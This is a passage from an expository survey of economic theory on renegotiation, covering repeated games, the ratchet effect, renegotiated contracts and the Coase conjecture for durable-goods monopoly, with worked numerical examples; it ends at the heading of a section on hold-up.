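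Other definitions appeared around the same time. In *Extending Renegotiation-Proofness to Infinite Horizon Games*, Asheim (1988) considered plans beyond the one in force, as strong renegotiation-proofness (SRP) does. James Bergin and Bentley MacLeod (1993) restated many of the definitions as axioms and worked out how they are related. Miller and Watson (2023) point out in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts* that each definition amounts to a view about which new agreements players would find credible.

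### What happens if the players fail to agree

None of these definitions covers what happens when one player makes a proposal and the other turns it down. Miller and Watson (2013), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, made bargaining part of the game. Their later article illustrates the theory with an employer and a worker. An effort of e costs the worker e² and brings the employer e + e², so the two together gain e. Each round has four steps:

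1. Chance picks one of them to make a proposal. The worker's probability of being picked, π, is her bargaining weight.
2. The proposer suggests what each of them should get from now on, and the other accepts or refuses. Neither answer binds anyone.
3. Each may pay the other money.
4. Either may sit out the round, in which case both get 0. Otherwise, the worker chooses her effort.

Since the talk binds nobody, the players could ignore it. Miller and Watson first assume that players honour any agreement on payoffs that some subgame-perfect equilibrium can deliver. This assumption rules out nothing, because the players can still be stuck in a bad equilibrium if a player who rejects a better offer is rewarded at the proposer's expense.

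They therefore add an assumption called no-fault disagreement. After a refusal, the players' behaviour can depend on what they did in earlier rounds, but not on who made the proposal, what it was, or who paid whom in that round. The players can also agree to move to any continuation already in their plan, or to the best plan that satisfies these conditions.

Suppose the worker has put in the agreed effort. If she and the employer fail to agree in the next round, she will do nothing in that round and they will bargain again in the one after. Both would rather agree than wait, and on average she gets a share π of their joint gain, or πe. If she shirked instead, disagreement would mean working one round without pay in return for better terms later, which leaves her with 0 overall. Effort lowers her payoff by (1 − δ)e² in the current round and raises it by δπe later, so she will put in at most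 πδ/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.5, subgame perfection allows the worker an effort of 1. Her effort falls to 0.5 with equal bargaining weights and to zero if the employer always makes the proposal. An employer with all the bargaining power can't credibly promise to reward her, because it will bargain the reward away when the reward is due.

In this theory, the players always reach the best agreement open to them, and past behaviour matters because it determines what they will do if they fail to agree. Such equilibria exist for every discount factor, unlike SRP equilibria, and in any given game they all have the same joint payoff. That payoff may be less than the most the players could earn together, even if they are patient. In an early draft, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, Miller and Watson defend wasteful disagreement by pointing to strikes and lockouts. These show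 that people who can't agree will hurt themselves, but the players in the model never disagree. Miller and Watson acknowledge that explaining a real strike would require adding something to the model, such as excessive optimism or private information.

### When it is dangerous to propose a change

Safronov and Strulovici do without the no-fault assumption. Each round of their model has five steps:

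1. Both players see the result of a public random draw, such as a coin toss.
2. They choose their actions at the same time.
3. They see each other's actions and receive their payoffs.
4. Chance sometimes gives one of them an opportunity to propose a new plan. That player may stay silent.
5. The other player accepts or refuses. If the proposal departs from the existing plan and the other accepts, they follow it from the next round. A refusal can also change what happens next.

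Safronov and Strulovici call a plan that works under these rules a contestable norm. Suppose two co-workers, Ann and Bob, are stuck in a routine that gives each of them 0.5, though they could get 1 each by cooperating. If Ann proposes cooperation and Bob refuses, the norm is to move to an arrangement that gives him 2 and Ann nothing. Bob would therefore refuse, and Ann, foreseeing this, never proposes it. The bad routine survives even though either of them could propose a better one and both would carry it out if they agreed.

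How bad a routine can be depends on how far the players' interests conflict. Among the outcomes that give both players at least what a hostile opponent could hold them to, each player has a favourite. When the players are patient and can make proposals very often, each must get at least what they would get in the other's favourite outcome, and any feasible payoffs above these minimums can persist. If both players have the same favourite, they must reach it. But in the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier sections, player 1's favourite outcome is (8/3, 0) and player 2's is (0, 8/3), so both minimums are 0. The possibility of renegotiation then rules out almost nothing that the folk theorem allows, and the players could be stuck with 0.01 each.

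Safronov and Strulovici mention foot-binding in China, which survived several attempted bans over the centuries, and societies that treat critics of a tradition as blasphemers or traitors. Punishing critics fits their mechanism. Foot-binding is weaker evidence, because a family that would have welcomed everyone stopping might still have feared stopping alone. For two business partners talking in private, no-fault disagreement seems the more natural assumption, since it is hard to see why an offer that would benefit both should count as an offence.

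### Money and the length of punishments

The theories also differ on what happens when players can pay each other. In Baliga and Evans's model, fines let patient players reach nearly efficient agreements, though the model doesn't predict how they will divide the gains. Safronov and Strulovici conclude almost the opposite. In a game where both players like the same outcome best, payments can make inefficient norms possible, because players can fine anyone who proposes a change and give the money to whoever rejects the proposal. No-fault disagreement blocks such fines.

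*Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov, 2025) summarises a theory the two economists have since developed, which makes a sharper prediction. The players return to efficient cooperation whenever they get a chance to renegotiate. These chances come as often as they can without destroying cooperation, so punishments are as short as possible.

Suppose a two-firm cartel earns 10 per round. Firm 1 has lower costs and would earn 12 by undercutting, while firm 2 would earn 8. If undercutting leads to one round of price war with no profits, then, ignoring discounting, firm 1 needs at least 6 per round to stay loyal and firm 2 needs at least 4. These add up to exactly 10. A shorter war would not keep both firms loyal, and a longer one would allow many other divisions. Each firm's profit is therefore proportional to what it could gain by cheating.

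One consequence is that becoming more productive can hurt a player. In a joint project where cheating means not contributing, a partner whose costs fall has less to gain by cheating and so gets a smaller payoff. The prediction applies to two players who don't randomise during punishments, and only in games that need wasteful punishments, which excludes the prisoner's dilemma because penance there wastes nothing. Safronov acknowledges that readers may question why players would always return to efficiency when this lets the offender escape punishment, but he argues that the prediction is at least testable.

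### Do past agreements still count?

Much of this disagreement is about whether an earlier agreement still matters once everyone would prefer another. Goldlücke and Kranz, in *Reconciling Relational Contracting and Holdup*, assume that new negotiations may begin in any round and that players then disregard earlier informal agreements. Rabin, in *Reneging and Renegotiation*, assumes that players will probably distrust the promises of someone who has cheated. In some games, this distrust allows much more cooperation than WRP does, because the offender can't persuade the victim to start over, but in others it rules out efficient agreements however patient the players are. The question remains open, and Pearce and Stacchetti (2023), in *Relational Contracts*, were still asking which threatened punishments would withstand attempts to renegotiate them.

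Suppose two players have agreed to defect for one round after any cheating. One then cheats, but both would rather skip the punishment and keep cooperating. If each still expects the other to follow the agreement, both will defect. If each thinks the agreement lapsed once neither wanted it, they will cooperate, and the threat will not deter anyone next time. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so we can't infer from them which of these expectations the players will have.

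## Theorems on hidden information: the ratchet effect and renegotiated long-term contracts

In most of the games so far, the players know what the others stand to gain or lose. Often, though, one party knows more than the other. Economists call the party who sets the terms the principal and the one with private knowledge the agent. The principal may be an employer and the agent a worker who knows her own ability, or the principal may be a regulator and the agent a firm that knows its own costs. The principal wants to learn what the agent knows, but will then want to use it against the agent. An agent who foresees this will try to hide it.

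### The ratchet effect

Suppose an employer needs a task done in each of two periods. The task is worth 10 to the employer and costs an able worker 2 and a less able one 6. Only the worker knows whether she is able, and the employer can promise a wage only for the current period. The discount factor δ can exceed 1 because the second period may be much longer than the first.

To separate the two kinds of worker, the employer might offer a first wage that only able workers will accept. A worker who accepts reveals that she is able, so the employer will pay her only 2 later, just enough to cover her cost. If she declines, the employer will assume she is less able and offer 6 later, which gives her a gain of 4. The first wage must therefore be at least 2 + 4δ. If δ = 2, that is 10, the whole value of the task. But a less able worker would accept 10 too, earn 4 more than her cost, and quit when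 the wage fell to 2. Separation fails in this way for any δ above 1, because the wage needed to attract the able worker then exceeds the less able worker's cost of 6.

The employer would do better if it could commit to ignoring what it learns. Suppose three workers in four are able. With commitment, the employer would offer 2 in both periods. Able workers would have no reason to hold out, so the employer would earn 8 from each of them, or 6 per worker on average, in each period. With δ = 2, this adds up to 18 over the two periods. Without commitment, able workers would not all accept 2 in the first period. If they did, the employer would infer that anyone who refused was less able and would offer her 6 in the second period, so able workers would refuse too. The most the employer can earn without commitment is 16, for example by paying everyone 6 in the first period, learning nothing, and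 offering 2 in the second.

The ratchet effect is the tendency to hold back good performance because revealing one's ability leads to harsher terms later. Managers in centrally planned economies had long known that a factory that beat its target would get a tougher one. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983; final version 1985) models a planner who cannot commit to how it will revise the firm's rewards. The planner pays a fixed sum plus a bonus per unit of output. A productive firm can hide by producing only as much as an unproductive one would. It loses some profit now, but earns more later the more strongly the planner believes it is unproductive. If the loss is small enough, the firm always hides. If the loss exceeds what the firm could gain later from a completely fooled planner, it reveals that it is productive. In between,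 it randomises, so low output makes the planner more confident, but not certain, that the firm is unproductive.

The planner can respond by paying a higher bonus in the first period. Freixas and colleagues prove that when a higher bonus makes hiding more expensive, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as it would be without a later period.

*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a regulator that sees a firm's costs but not how much of them is due to poor technology and how much to lack of effort. The regulator also cannot promise to ignore this period's costs when setting the next period's terms, perhaps because one government cannot bind the next. Laffont and Tirole proved that such a regulator can never fully separate firms whose efficiency can take any value within a range, although two kinds of firm are relatively easy to tell apart.

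The proof compares each firm with its nearest neighbours. Suppose every firm reveals its exact efficiency, and the regulator then leaves it no profit in the second period. Let g be the rate at which a firm's first-period profit changes as it imitates slightly less efficient firms. There are two ways to cheat:

- The firm can imitate a slightly more efficient firm and quit before the second period. This is unprofitable only if g ≥ 0.
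- The firm can imitate a slightly less efficient one. The regulator will then overestimate its costs in the second period and overpay it by the difference. This is unprofitable only if g + δ ≤ 0.

The two conditions cannot both hold when δ is positive, so some firms with different efficiencies must behave alike. With finitely many types of firm, separation may be feasible, but the cost targets it requires become implausibly extreme as the types get closer together. When the regulator is only slightly uncertain about efficiency, the best simple policy is a single cost target for all types. A regulator that could commit would instead offer the same scheme in both periods and promise not to use what it had learned.

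### More periods and more workers

In *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, Gerardi and Maestri (2020) let the relationship continue indefinitely. In each period the employer offers a choice of contracts, each with a wage and a quality of work, and a worker who rejects them all leaves for good. As both sides become very patient, only two outcomes remain. If able workers are rare, the employer offers everyone the most profitable contract that a less able worker will accept, and never learns who is able. If able workers are common, it offers a contract that only they will accept, and the less able leave at once.

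The dividing line is the ratio of the profit from a less able worker to the profit from an able one, when each produces the efficient quality. With the example's profits of 4 and 8, it would be one half. Both outcomes are wasteful, because able workers produce too low a quality in one and the employer loses workers worth hiring in the other.

This result assumes that a rejection ends the relationship, which is itself a kind of commitment. Gerardi and Maestri show that if the employer can make new offers after a rejection, a patient employer can earn almost as much as with full commitment, although many other outcomes are also possible. A worker who accepts bad terms can expect nothing better afterwards, so she refuses them, and the employer then has no reason to offer them.

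An employer may also keep its word because other workers are watching. In *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2024), an employer has a very large number of workers, all of whom can see if it breaks a promise to any of them. Able workers reveal their ability a few at a time. Each gets high pay for heavy work over several periods, and then her wage falls until it only covers her cost of working. The employer can't pay the whole reward at once, because less able workers would take the money and quit. It keeps paying because the able workers who haven't yet revealed their ability never would if it stopped.

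When players are patient, either all the able workers eventually reveal themselves or none do. They all do if the information the employer gains by keeping its promises for one more period is worth more than what it loses through rewards and inefficient overwork. Ekmekci and colleagues assume that able workers are not too common and that workers who have seen one broken promise never reveal anything again. This punishment is as unforgiving as grim trigger, so the employer's promises are credible only if it can't persuade the workers to start over after it breaks one.

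### Long-term contracts that both sides can rewrite

Under short-term contracts, the employer can revise its offers without the worker's consent. The obvious remedy is a contract for both periods, which it can't change alone. In the two-period example, the employer could offer 2 now and 6 later to anyone who works in both periods, and 6 later to anyone who starts in the later period. An able worker gains 4 in the later period either way, so she is willing to start now. A less able worker would lose 4 by starting now and could not recover it by quitting. The contracts therefore separate the two kinds of worker for any δ. The employer would like to cut the able worker's later wage once she has revealed her ability, but she won't agree.

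Even so, the employer can't earn the 18 that full commitment would bring. Earning 18 would require a contract that bars anyone who didn't start at a wage of 2 from ever working. This clause is wasteful, because a less able worker can do a task worth 10 at a cost of 6. Its only purpose is to stop able workers from imitating her. After the first period it no longer serves that purpose, so both the employer and the less able worker would gain by dropping it. Able workers foresee this, so they wait for the wage of 6.

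When the parties can rewrite a contract, economists find the best one using the renegotiation-proofness principle, which lets them consider only contracts that nobody will want to rewrite. Fudenberg and Tirole (1988) give the argument in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*. If the parties are going to replace one contract with another, they can sign the replacement at the start and get the same result. They won't want to rewrite the replacement, because the principal would have proposed anything better when rewriting the original. The argument relies on the principal making the offers.

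The principle also implies that parties who can write a complete contract never benefit from being able to renegotiate it. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) point out in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* that the parties could have put any useful change into the original contract. But being able to renegotiate can hurt them, because they can no longer rely on wasteful terms to deter imitation.

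*Renegotiation and Information Revelation Over Time* (Dewatripont 1989) analysed this problem in labour contracts where the firm has private information about its profitability. Dewatripont and Maskin describe a simpler case, in which a firm buys insurance against bad times from an insurer who can see how many people it employs but not how profitable it is. With commitment, the best contract requires a firm that claims to be in trouble to employ fewer people than would be efficient, which is especially costly for a firm that is doing well. But if the firm cuts jobs in the first period, the insurer learns that times are bad, and both sides gain by restoring the jobs in the second. A firm that is doing well can then collect the insurance by cutting jobs for only one period.

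If the firm can't adjust employment between the periods, there is nothing left to renegotiate, so inflexibility can be valuable. Dewatripont and Maskin also show that the insurer may do better not to monitor employment in the first period, because it could learn things that would make both sides want to rewrite the contract.

Another option is to delay learning. In the worker example, the contracts that separate workers at once earn the employer 6 + 4δ per worker. Paying everyone 6 at first and offering 2 later earns 4 + 6δ, which is more if δ is above 1. According to Dewatripont and Maskin, later work by Laffont and Tirole on military procurement similarly found that if the second period is long enough compared with the first, it is best for different types to behave alike in the first.

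Hart and Tirole (1988) examined a seller who rents out a good without knowing how much the buyer values it. When the parties can renegotiate a long-term contract, the outcome is closely related to the Coase conjecture, which the next section covers. Gerardi and Maestri explain that under short-term contracts, if the parties are patient, buyers with high and low valuations both end up renting the good in every period. This is efficient because both value the good at more than it costs. If enough buyers have the low valuation, the seller loses nothing by being unable to commit.

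### When the effort is already spent

Renegotiation can also undermine a contract when the agent has no private information at the outset. Dewatripont and Maskin give the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that the pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the test has served its purpose and everyone would be happy to cancel it, but pupils who expect the cancellation won't study.

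Fudenberg and Tirole apply this reasoning to pay. A worker signs a contract and chooses how hard to work. The employer can't observe her effort, so it has to reward success, which exposes her to risk that she dislikes and the employer doesn't mind. After she has done the work, but before anyone knows whether the project has succeeded, the employer can propose new terms. The risk no longer motivates her at that point, so both would prefer a fixed wage, but if she expects a fixed wage, she will slack off.

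Suppose hard work raises the chance of success from 1/4 to 3/4. The worker's utility from a wage of w is √w, minus 2 if she works hard or 1 if she slacks. The cheapest contract that makes hard work worthwhile pays 6.25 for success and 0.25 for failure, or 4.75 on average if she works hard. Once she has worked hard, she would accept a fixed wage of 4 in place of this gamble. An employer sure of her effort would therefore offer it, but she would then have done better to slack and receive the same wage.

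So, as Fudenberg and Tirole prove, the worker slacks with some probability under any contract that survives renegotiation. The employer then also offers a fixed wage of 1, meant for a worker who has slacked. Making the gamble safer would make it more attractive to slackers, so the employer would have to raise their fixed wage too. This costs more the more likely the worker is to have slacked. In this example, Fudenberg and Tirole's formula gives a maximum probability of hard work of 4/7.

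The worker need not toss a coin, because Fudenberg and Tirole show that almost the same thing happens if workers differ slightly in how much they dislike effort and each knows her own dislike. For some preferences, including those in this example, the employer can also raise the 4/7 by paying more than it needs to attract the worker. Well-paid slackers are more expensive to please, so renegotiation becomes less tempting. The extra pay is worthwhile only if success is valuable enough. Fudenberg and Tirole thought the theory fitted the freedom many executives had to convert a safe bonus into stock options, but they presented this only as a casual impression.

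### Renegotiation without friction

The two-period models give the parties few chances to rewrite their contract. Strulovici's *Contract Negotiation and the Coase Conjecture* (2016, final version 2017) allows any number. In each round, the principal proposes new contracts, and the agent accepts one or keeps the current one. With probability η, the talks then end and the current contract takes effect. If η = 1, the principal makes only one offer, which amounts to full commitment. As η approaches 0, every equilibrium leads to the same result, in which each type of agent almost certainly gets a contract that is efficient for that type. These contracts don't depend on the principal's initial beliefs.

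In Gerardi and Maestri's model, short-term contracts between patient parties led to waste. With a renegotiated long-term contract, the agent can always keep the existing contract in force, so revealing her type doesn't expose her to worse terms. The principal also can't credibly leave any waste in place to extract more from her. Strulovici adds that the principal proposes nearly efficient contracts almost immediately, so an observer would see little renegotiation. Finding few amendments in real contracts therefore wouldn't show that the parties were unable to amend them.

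The theorem assumes that there are two types of agent, that the uninformed side makes the offers, and that the principal's costs don't depend on the agent's type. The last assumption fails in insurance, where low-risk customers value cover less and are cheaper to cover. Gretschko and Wambach, in *Contract (Re-)Negotiation with Private and Common Values*, show that inefficient contracts can then survive unlimited renegotiation, including contracts that both types sometimes choose. For some of these contracts, no single change would benefit the insurer and both types of customer.

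The result also depends on whether the agent's type is continuous or discrete. *Stable Contracts Under Renegotiation* (Gretschko and Wambach, 2023) defines a contract as stable if the parties can't improve on it by moving to another stable one. If the agent's type can take any value in a range, the principal does best with stable contracts that each serve a whole group of types and are efficient only for the lowest type in the group. If types are discrete, only efficient separation is stable, as in Strulovici's theorem.

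### Choosing what the principal learns

The revelation principle simplifies hidden-information problems when the principal can fully commit. Whatever the principal can achieve with some set of rules, it can also achieve by asking the agent for her type and giving her no reason to lie. Without commitment, this result fails because the principal will use a truthful answer against the agent.

Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, restored a version of the principle for a principal who can commit only to the current period's rules. The agent reports her type privately to a device, which determines what happens in this period and gives the principal a belief, meaning a probability for each type. Doval and Skreta prove that such devices can reproduce every equilibrium outcome of more complicated rules, with the agent always telling the truth. The device must satisfy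 four conditions:

- The agent is willing to take part.
- She gains nothing by lying.
- The beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, average out to what the principal believed at the start.
- The principal's later choices are the best ones for it, given the belief it has received.

In the worker example, the device could assign two thirds of the able workers to the task at a wage of 2 and signal to the employer that they are able. It could leave the remaining able workers and all the less able ones idle in the first period, and signal that half of this group are able. Each belief applies to half of all workers, so the beliefs average to the prior probability of 3/4. In the second period, the employer expects to earn 4 from an idle worker whether it offers 2 or 6, so it is willing to offer 2. Able workers then gain nothing by claiming to be less able. With δ = 2, the employer earns 16,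 the same as when it pays everyone 6 at first.

The employer must not see the workers' reports. If it did, it would know which of the idle workers were less able and would offer them 6. The employer no longer has to promise not to use what it knows, but someone has to keep the reports from it.

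## Theorems on monopoly: a seller who competes with its own future prices

A seller can learn about its customers from the prices they refuse, much as an employer can learn about its workers from the offers they accept. Suppose a monopolist sells a good that never wears out, so nobody needs more than one. Half the customers value it at 10 and half at 4, but the seller can't tell them apart, and the good costs nothing to make. If the seller could commit to one price forever, it would charge 10 and earn an average of 5 per customer, compared with 4 if it charged 4. But once the customers who value the good at 10 have bought it, everyone left values it at 4, and the seller will want to cut the price.

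The seller would make such a cut unilaterally, but it resembles renegotiation because the seller and the remaining customers would all gain from any price a little below 4. The customers who paid 10 may resent the cut, but they already own the good and have no say in it.

In *Durability and Monopoly*, Coase (1972) argued that customers would expect a durable-goods monopolist to cut its price later. He imagined someone who owned all the land in the United States. After selling some of it at the monopoly price, the owner would want to sell more at a lower price, so buyers would wait for it. The Coase conjecture is that a seller of a durable good that cannot commit to future prices loses its monopoly power as price changes become frequent.

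### Working back from the last price cut

A customer who values the good at 10 and expects a price of 4 in the next period gains 6 by waiting, which is worth 6δ today, where δ is the discount factor. She will therefore pay at most 10 − 6δ now, which is 4.6 at δ = 0.9 and 4.06 at δ = 0.99. The more often the seller can change its price, the shorter her wait for the next one and the closer δ is to 1. If the seller charges 10 − 6δ and then 4, it earns an average of 5 − δ per customer. At δ = 0.99 that is 4.01, only slightly more than if it had charged everyone 4 at the start.

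With more eager customers, the seller can delay the final price cut. Suppose 95% of customers value the good at 10. The game has no fixed last period, but selling still ends. Once fewer than 40% of the remaining customers value the good at 10, the seller does best to charge 4 and sell to everyone. One period earlier, eager customers pay at most 10 − 6δ. An eager customer who expects that price next period would gain 6δ then, which is worth 6δ² now, so she pays at most 10 − 6δ² now. By the same reasoning, the price n periods before the final cut is 10 − 6δⁿ.

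This price is well above 4 only if n is large, and the seller can't make n large. Each extra period delays all of the seller's later income, so holding out is worthwhile only if it sells to a substantial share of the remaining customers in the meantime. Shorter periods reduce the income lost to delay, but they also reduce the extra price that customers will pay to avoid waiting, so they don't make holding out more attractive. At δ = 0.99, the seller opens at about 4.29 and reaches 4 five periods later. If it could commit to a price, it would charge 10 throughout.

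A known last period would restore some of the seller's power, because in that period it has no future prices to compete with. In the earlier case where half the customers value the good at 10, a seller with only two periods and δ = 0.99 can refuse to sell in the first period, charge 10 in the second, and earn 4.95 per customer. The later the deadline, the less the seller earns by waiting for it. The seller must also be unable to reopen after the deadline, since with unsold goods and willing customers it would have every reason to do so.

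The freedom to revise hurts the seller but helps the customers, and it raises the total gain from trade. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, it can leave both players worse off. At a permanent price of 10, half the customers never get the good, so trade creates an average value of 5 per customer. At a price of 4, everyone gets it, and the average is 7.

### The proofs and their conditions

McAfee and Wiseman (2008), in *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture*, credit the first formal proofs of the conjecture to Nancy Stokey and Jeremy Bulow. Stokey (1981), in *Rational Expectations and Durable Goods Pricing*, showed that the result depends on how customers form their expectations. Almost any path of sales is consistent with correct expectations if a tiny change in the amount already sold can completely change what customers expect. If their expectations vary continuously with the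 amount sold, only Coase's outcome is possible, and the seller supplies the whole market at once and makes no profit. She also found that as the periods between price changes get longer, the seller's profit approaches what it could earn by renting out the good.

In *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985) treated the customers as players in the game and distinguished two cases. In the "gap" case, every customer values the good at more than it costs to make, as in the example. The equilibrium path is unique except at special parameter values, and the seller serves everyone in a finite number of periods. As the periods get shorter, the opening price falls to the lowest customer valuation. That valuation can be well above cost, so the seller may still make a good profit.

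In the "no gap" case, some customers value the good at barely more than it costs to produce. There is always somebody left to sell to, so the market never closes and there is no final price cut to work back from. Gul and his colleagues found infinitely many equilibria even in simple examples. They proved Coase's conjecture for the stationary ones, in which customers' decisions depend only on the current price. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and production is free, a seller who can commit charges 0.5 and earns 0.25 per customer. In the simplest stationary equilibrium, a seller who can't commit opens at 0.24 when δ = 0.9 and at 0.09 when δ = 0.99, and earns half the opening price per customer.

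Ausubel and Deneckere (1989), in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, showed that without stationarity, when customers can react to past prices, the seller can earn anything from zero to the full monopoly profit in the no-gap case as periods get shorter. In the high-profit equilibria, customers expect the price to start high and fall slowly. If the seller ever cuts it faster than they expect, they conclude that it will go on cutting as in the stationary equilibrium, and they will then pay hardly more than cost. The seller would lose almost all its future profit, so it lowers the price slowly.

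Both sides would want to cancel a grim-trigger punishment, but here the customers would refuse because they get the good for next to nothing. However, this punishment requires many customers to change their expectations together. It also fails in the gap case, where the only equilibrium is the stationary one.

Reputation can also mean that customers are unsure whether the seller can commit. Kim examined a seller that may be bound to whatever price it chooses at the start. Unless customers think the seller is sufficiently likely to be bound, it charges the competitive price even if it is bound.

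### Ways to keep the price up

According to the Fraser Institute's *Problems of Monopoly* (2023), Coase suggested renting the good out or making it less durable. A monopolist that rents faces its customers again every period. It can't attract new customers with a lower rent without also lowering the rent for existing ones, so it has no reason to go below the monopoly rent. Bulow argued in *Durable-Goods Monopolists* (1982) that this is why a monopolist gains by renting. Some economists have given the same explanation for why IBM rented out its business machines, though McAfee and Wiseman describe the evidence as scant.

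Renting works only if the seller doesn't know who its tenants are. If it recognises a tenant who once paid a high rent, it will keep charging her more. She expects this, so she is reluctant to pay a high rent at the start, which is known as the ratchet effect. Hart and Tirole showed that renting can then be worse for the seller than selling, and that long-term rental contracts open to renegotiation again produce Coase's outcome.

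The written refund promise from the first section has a similar effect. After selling to half the customers at 10, the seller could earn 4 from each remaining customer by cutting the price to 4, but would owe each earlier customer a refund of 6.

McAfee and Wiseman found that limited capacity can commit a seller to selling slowly, without any promise. Selling to the whole market at once takes enormous capacity. The owner of all American land, for example, would have to hire and train a great many sales agents. Suppose capacity costs something, however little, and the seller can buy more at any time. Once few enough customers remain, extra capacity isn't worth buying. Working back from there, customers conclude that a seller who starts with modest capacity will never expand it. They therefore expect the price to fall slowly, and the eager ones pay a high price to avoid the wait.

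If the seller can change its price often enough and the gap is small, its profit is at least 29.8% of the full monopoly profit. When demand is linear, it earns about 56%, and at an interest rate of 5% a year it sells to only about 1.9% of the market annually. If capacity were free, the profit would disappear. *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs* (Kahn, 1986) had earlier assumed that each extra unit costs more to produce than the last, which also slows the seller down. McAfee and Wiseman point out that the profit in Kahn's model vanishes gradually as this cost falls to zero, whereas in their own model even a negligible capacity cost preserves a large profit.

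In *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture*, Board and Pycia (2014) assumed that customers can leave for good and take an alternative. Suppose customers value the good at either 4 or 10, and the alternative is worth 1 to everyone. A customer who values the good at 4 will pay at most 3. The seller has no reason to charge less than that, so this customer can't get more than 1 by staying. Since 1 today is better than 1 later, the customer leaves immediately. Anyone who stays must therefore value the good at 10, and the seller can hold the price at 9. Coase's argument depends on low-value customers who are willing to wait, and even a small alternative makes them leave.

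The number of customers matters too. When there are many, no single customer's decision affects the price. Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski (1989), in *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand*, instead assumed finitely many customers. In one equilibrium, the seller charges close to what the customer with the highest valuation would pay until she buys, then lowers the price to near the next highest valuation. Each customer knows that the price won't fall until she has bought, so she gains nothing by waiting. McAfee and Wiseman object that a seller would need to know an unreasonable amount about its customers to do this.

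*More Goods Means More Commitment* (Whitmeyer 2026) shows how a seller with many different goods can gain by selling them together. Suppose one buyer values each of K goods at either 10 or 4, with equal probability and independently of the others. If she expects each good to sell for 4 in the next period, she will pay up to 10 − 6δ today for a good she values at 10, and up to 4 for one she values at 4. The average is 7 − 3δ per good, which is slightly more than 4. With many goods, the seller can predict the total she will pay quite accurately, so it can offer the whole collection for slightly less than that and be almost sure she will buy. This earns more than selling the goods at 4 each, so the price can't be 4 in equilibrium.

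Whitmeyer proved that if K(1 − δ) grows without limit, the seller's revenue approaches 7 per good and the buyer keeps almost nothing. If δ approaches 1 fast enough relative to the number of goods, revenue falls to 4 per good. The seller also has to negotiate over all the goods together, because patient buyers would again pay only about 4 for each good if they negotiated separately for each one.

Selling different versions of a good can also help a seller who cannot commit to future prices. Li (2026), in *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment*, considers a broker who sells customer data to a firm with private information about its costs. If the broker can offer a full menu of datasets and prices, it earns as much as it would with commitment. Under Li's assumptions, the best menu sells something to every type of firm immediately, so no buyers remain for whom the broker would later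 cut its price. If the broker can offer only one dataset at a time and the parties are patient, many outcomes are possible, from one where it charges a single low price to one where it earns nearly the commitment profit.

### A contract that the seller can replace

The same mathematics describes bargaining with a single buyer whose valuation the seller doesn't know, if we treat the share of eager customers as the probability that this buyer is eager. This version lets experimenters test the theory with pairs of people, and makes it easier to ask whether the seller could do better than simply naming a price.

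Doval and Skreta (2020), in *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, applied their devices from the previous section to this problem, again assuming the seller can commit only to the current period's rules. Even with these devices, the seller can do no better than post a price in each period. A seller with full commitment would also post a price, but would never change it, even when both sides knew they could still gain from trading. Without that commitment, the seller's profit falls to the low valuation as δ approaches 1.

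Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2021), in *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, reached a different conclusion by letting contracts carry over from one period to the next. At the start of each period, the seller can keep the existing contract or replace it without the buyer's consent. The seller is bound only to complete any sale the current contract requires in that period, just as a shop must sell at its posted price. Even with this limited commitment, the seller's best equilibrium profit stays above the low valuation by an amount that doesn't shrink as δ approaches 1.

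To see how, suppose again that the buyer values the good at 10 with probability 95% and at 4 otherwise. With these numbers, their contract works as follows:

1. In the first period, the buyer reports her valuation to the contract, and the seller can't see the report. If she reports 10, she gets the good with a probability of about 96.5%, at a price of about 6.11. If she reports 4, she gets nothing yet.
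2. In every later period, the contract sells her the good with the same small probability whatever she reported, at a price equal to her reported valuation. At δ = 0.99, this probability is about 1.7%.

If there is no sale in the first period, the seller's estimate of the probability that the buyer values the good at 10 falls from 95% to 40%. After that the seller learns nothing, because both kinds of buyer are equally likely to get the good in each period.

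If the seller now replaces the contract, it loses the buyer's report and has to start again with a buyer who is probably not eager. Even if it could fully commit from then on, it could expect only 4, either by charging 4 or by charging 10 and selling with 40% probability. The existing contract includes the report, so the seller can use it to charge each kind of buyer her full valuation, which averages 6.4. After allowing for the delay, this is worth about 4.04, so the seller keeps the contract.

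The delay also removes the buyer's incentive to understate her value. If she values the good at 10 and reports 4, she eventually pays only 4, but she can expect to wait so long that she gains no more than by telling the truth. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the wait after the first period averages about 12 years. The seller's initial expected profit is about 5.94, compared with 4 under the Coase conjecture and 9.5 with full commitment.

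Waiting 12 years to sell a good that costs nothing to produce is wasteful, and both sides would gain from an earlier sale. But to write a faster contract, the seller would have to ask for the buyer's valuation again, and an eager buyer would demand a discount for revealing it. The seller could instead keep the contract and add a side offer to sell at 4 whenever the contract doesn't call for a sale. Brzustowski and colleagues chose the probabilities so that adding this offer would earn the seller no more than leaving the contract alone.

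They don't know which contract is best for the seller, and they don't rule out other equilibria in which it earns less. Their result also depends on keeping the buyer's report from the seller, but they had in mind smart contracts, which are programs that carry out trades automatically, often on public networks where anyone can read the messages. They suggest the buyer could encrypt her report and keep the key. The assumption that the seller can replace the contract is realistic for such programs. They cite a count in which 12 of the 15 most popular decentralised finance systems had administrator keys that let the issuer still exercise control.

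## Theorems on investment: hold-up and contracts written with renegotiation in mind

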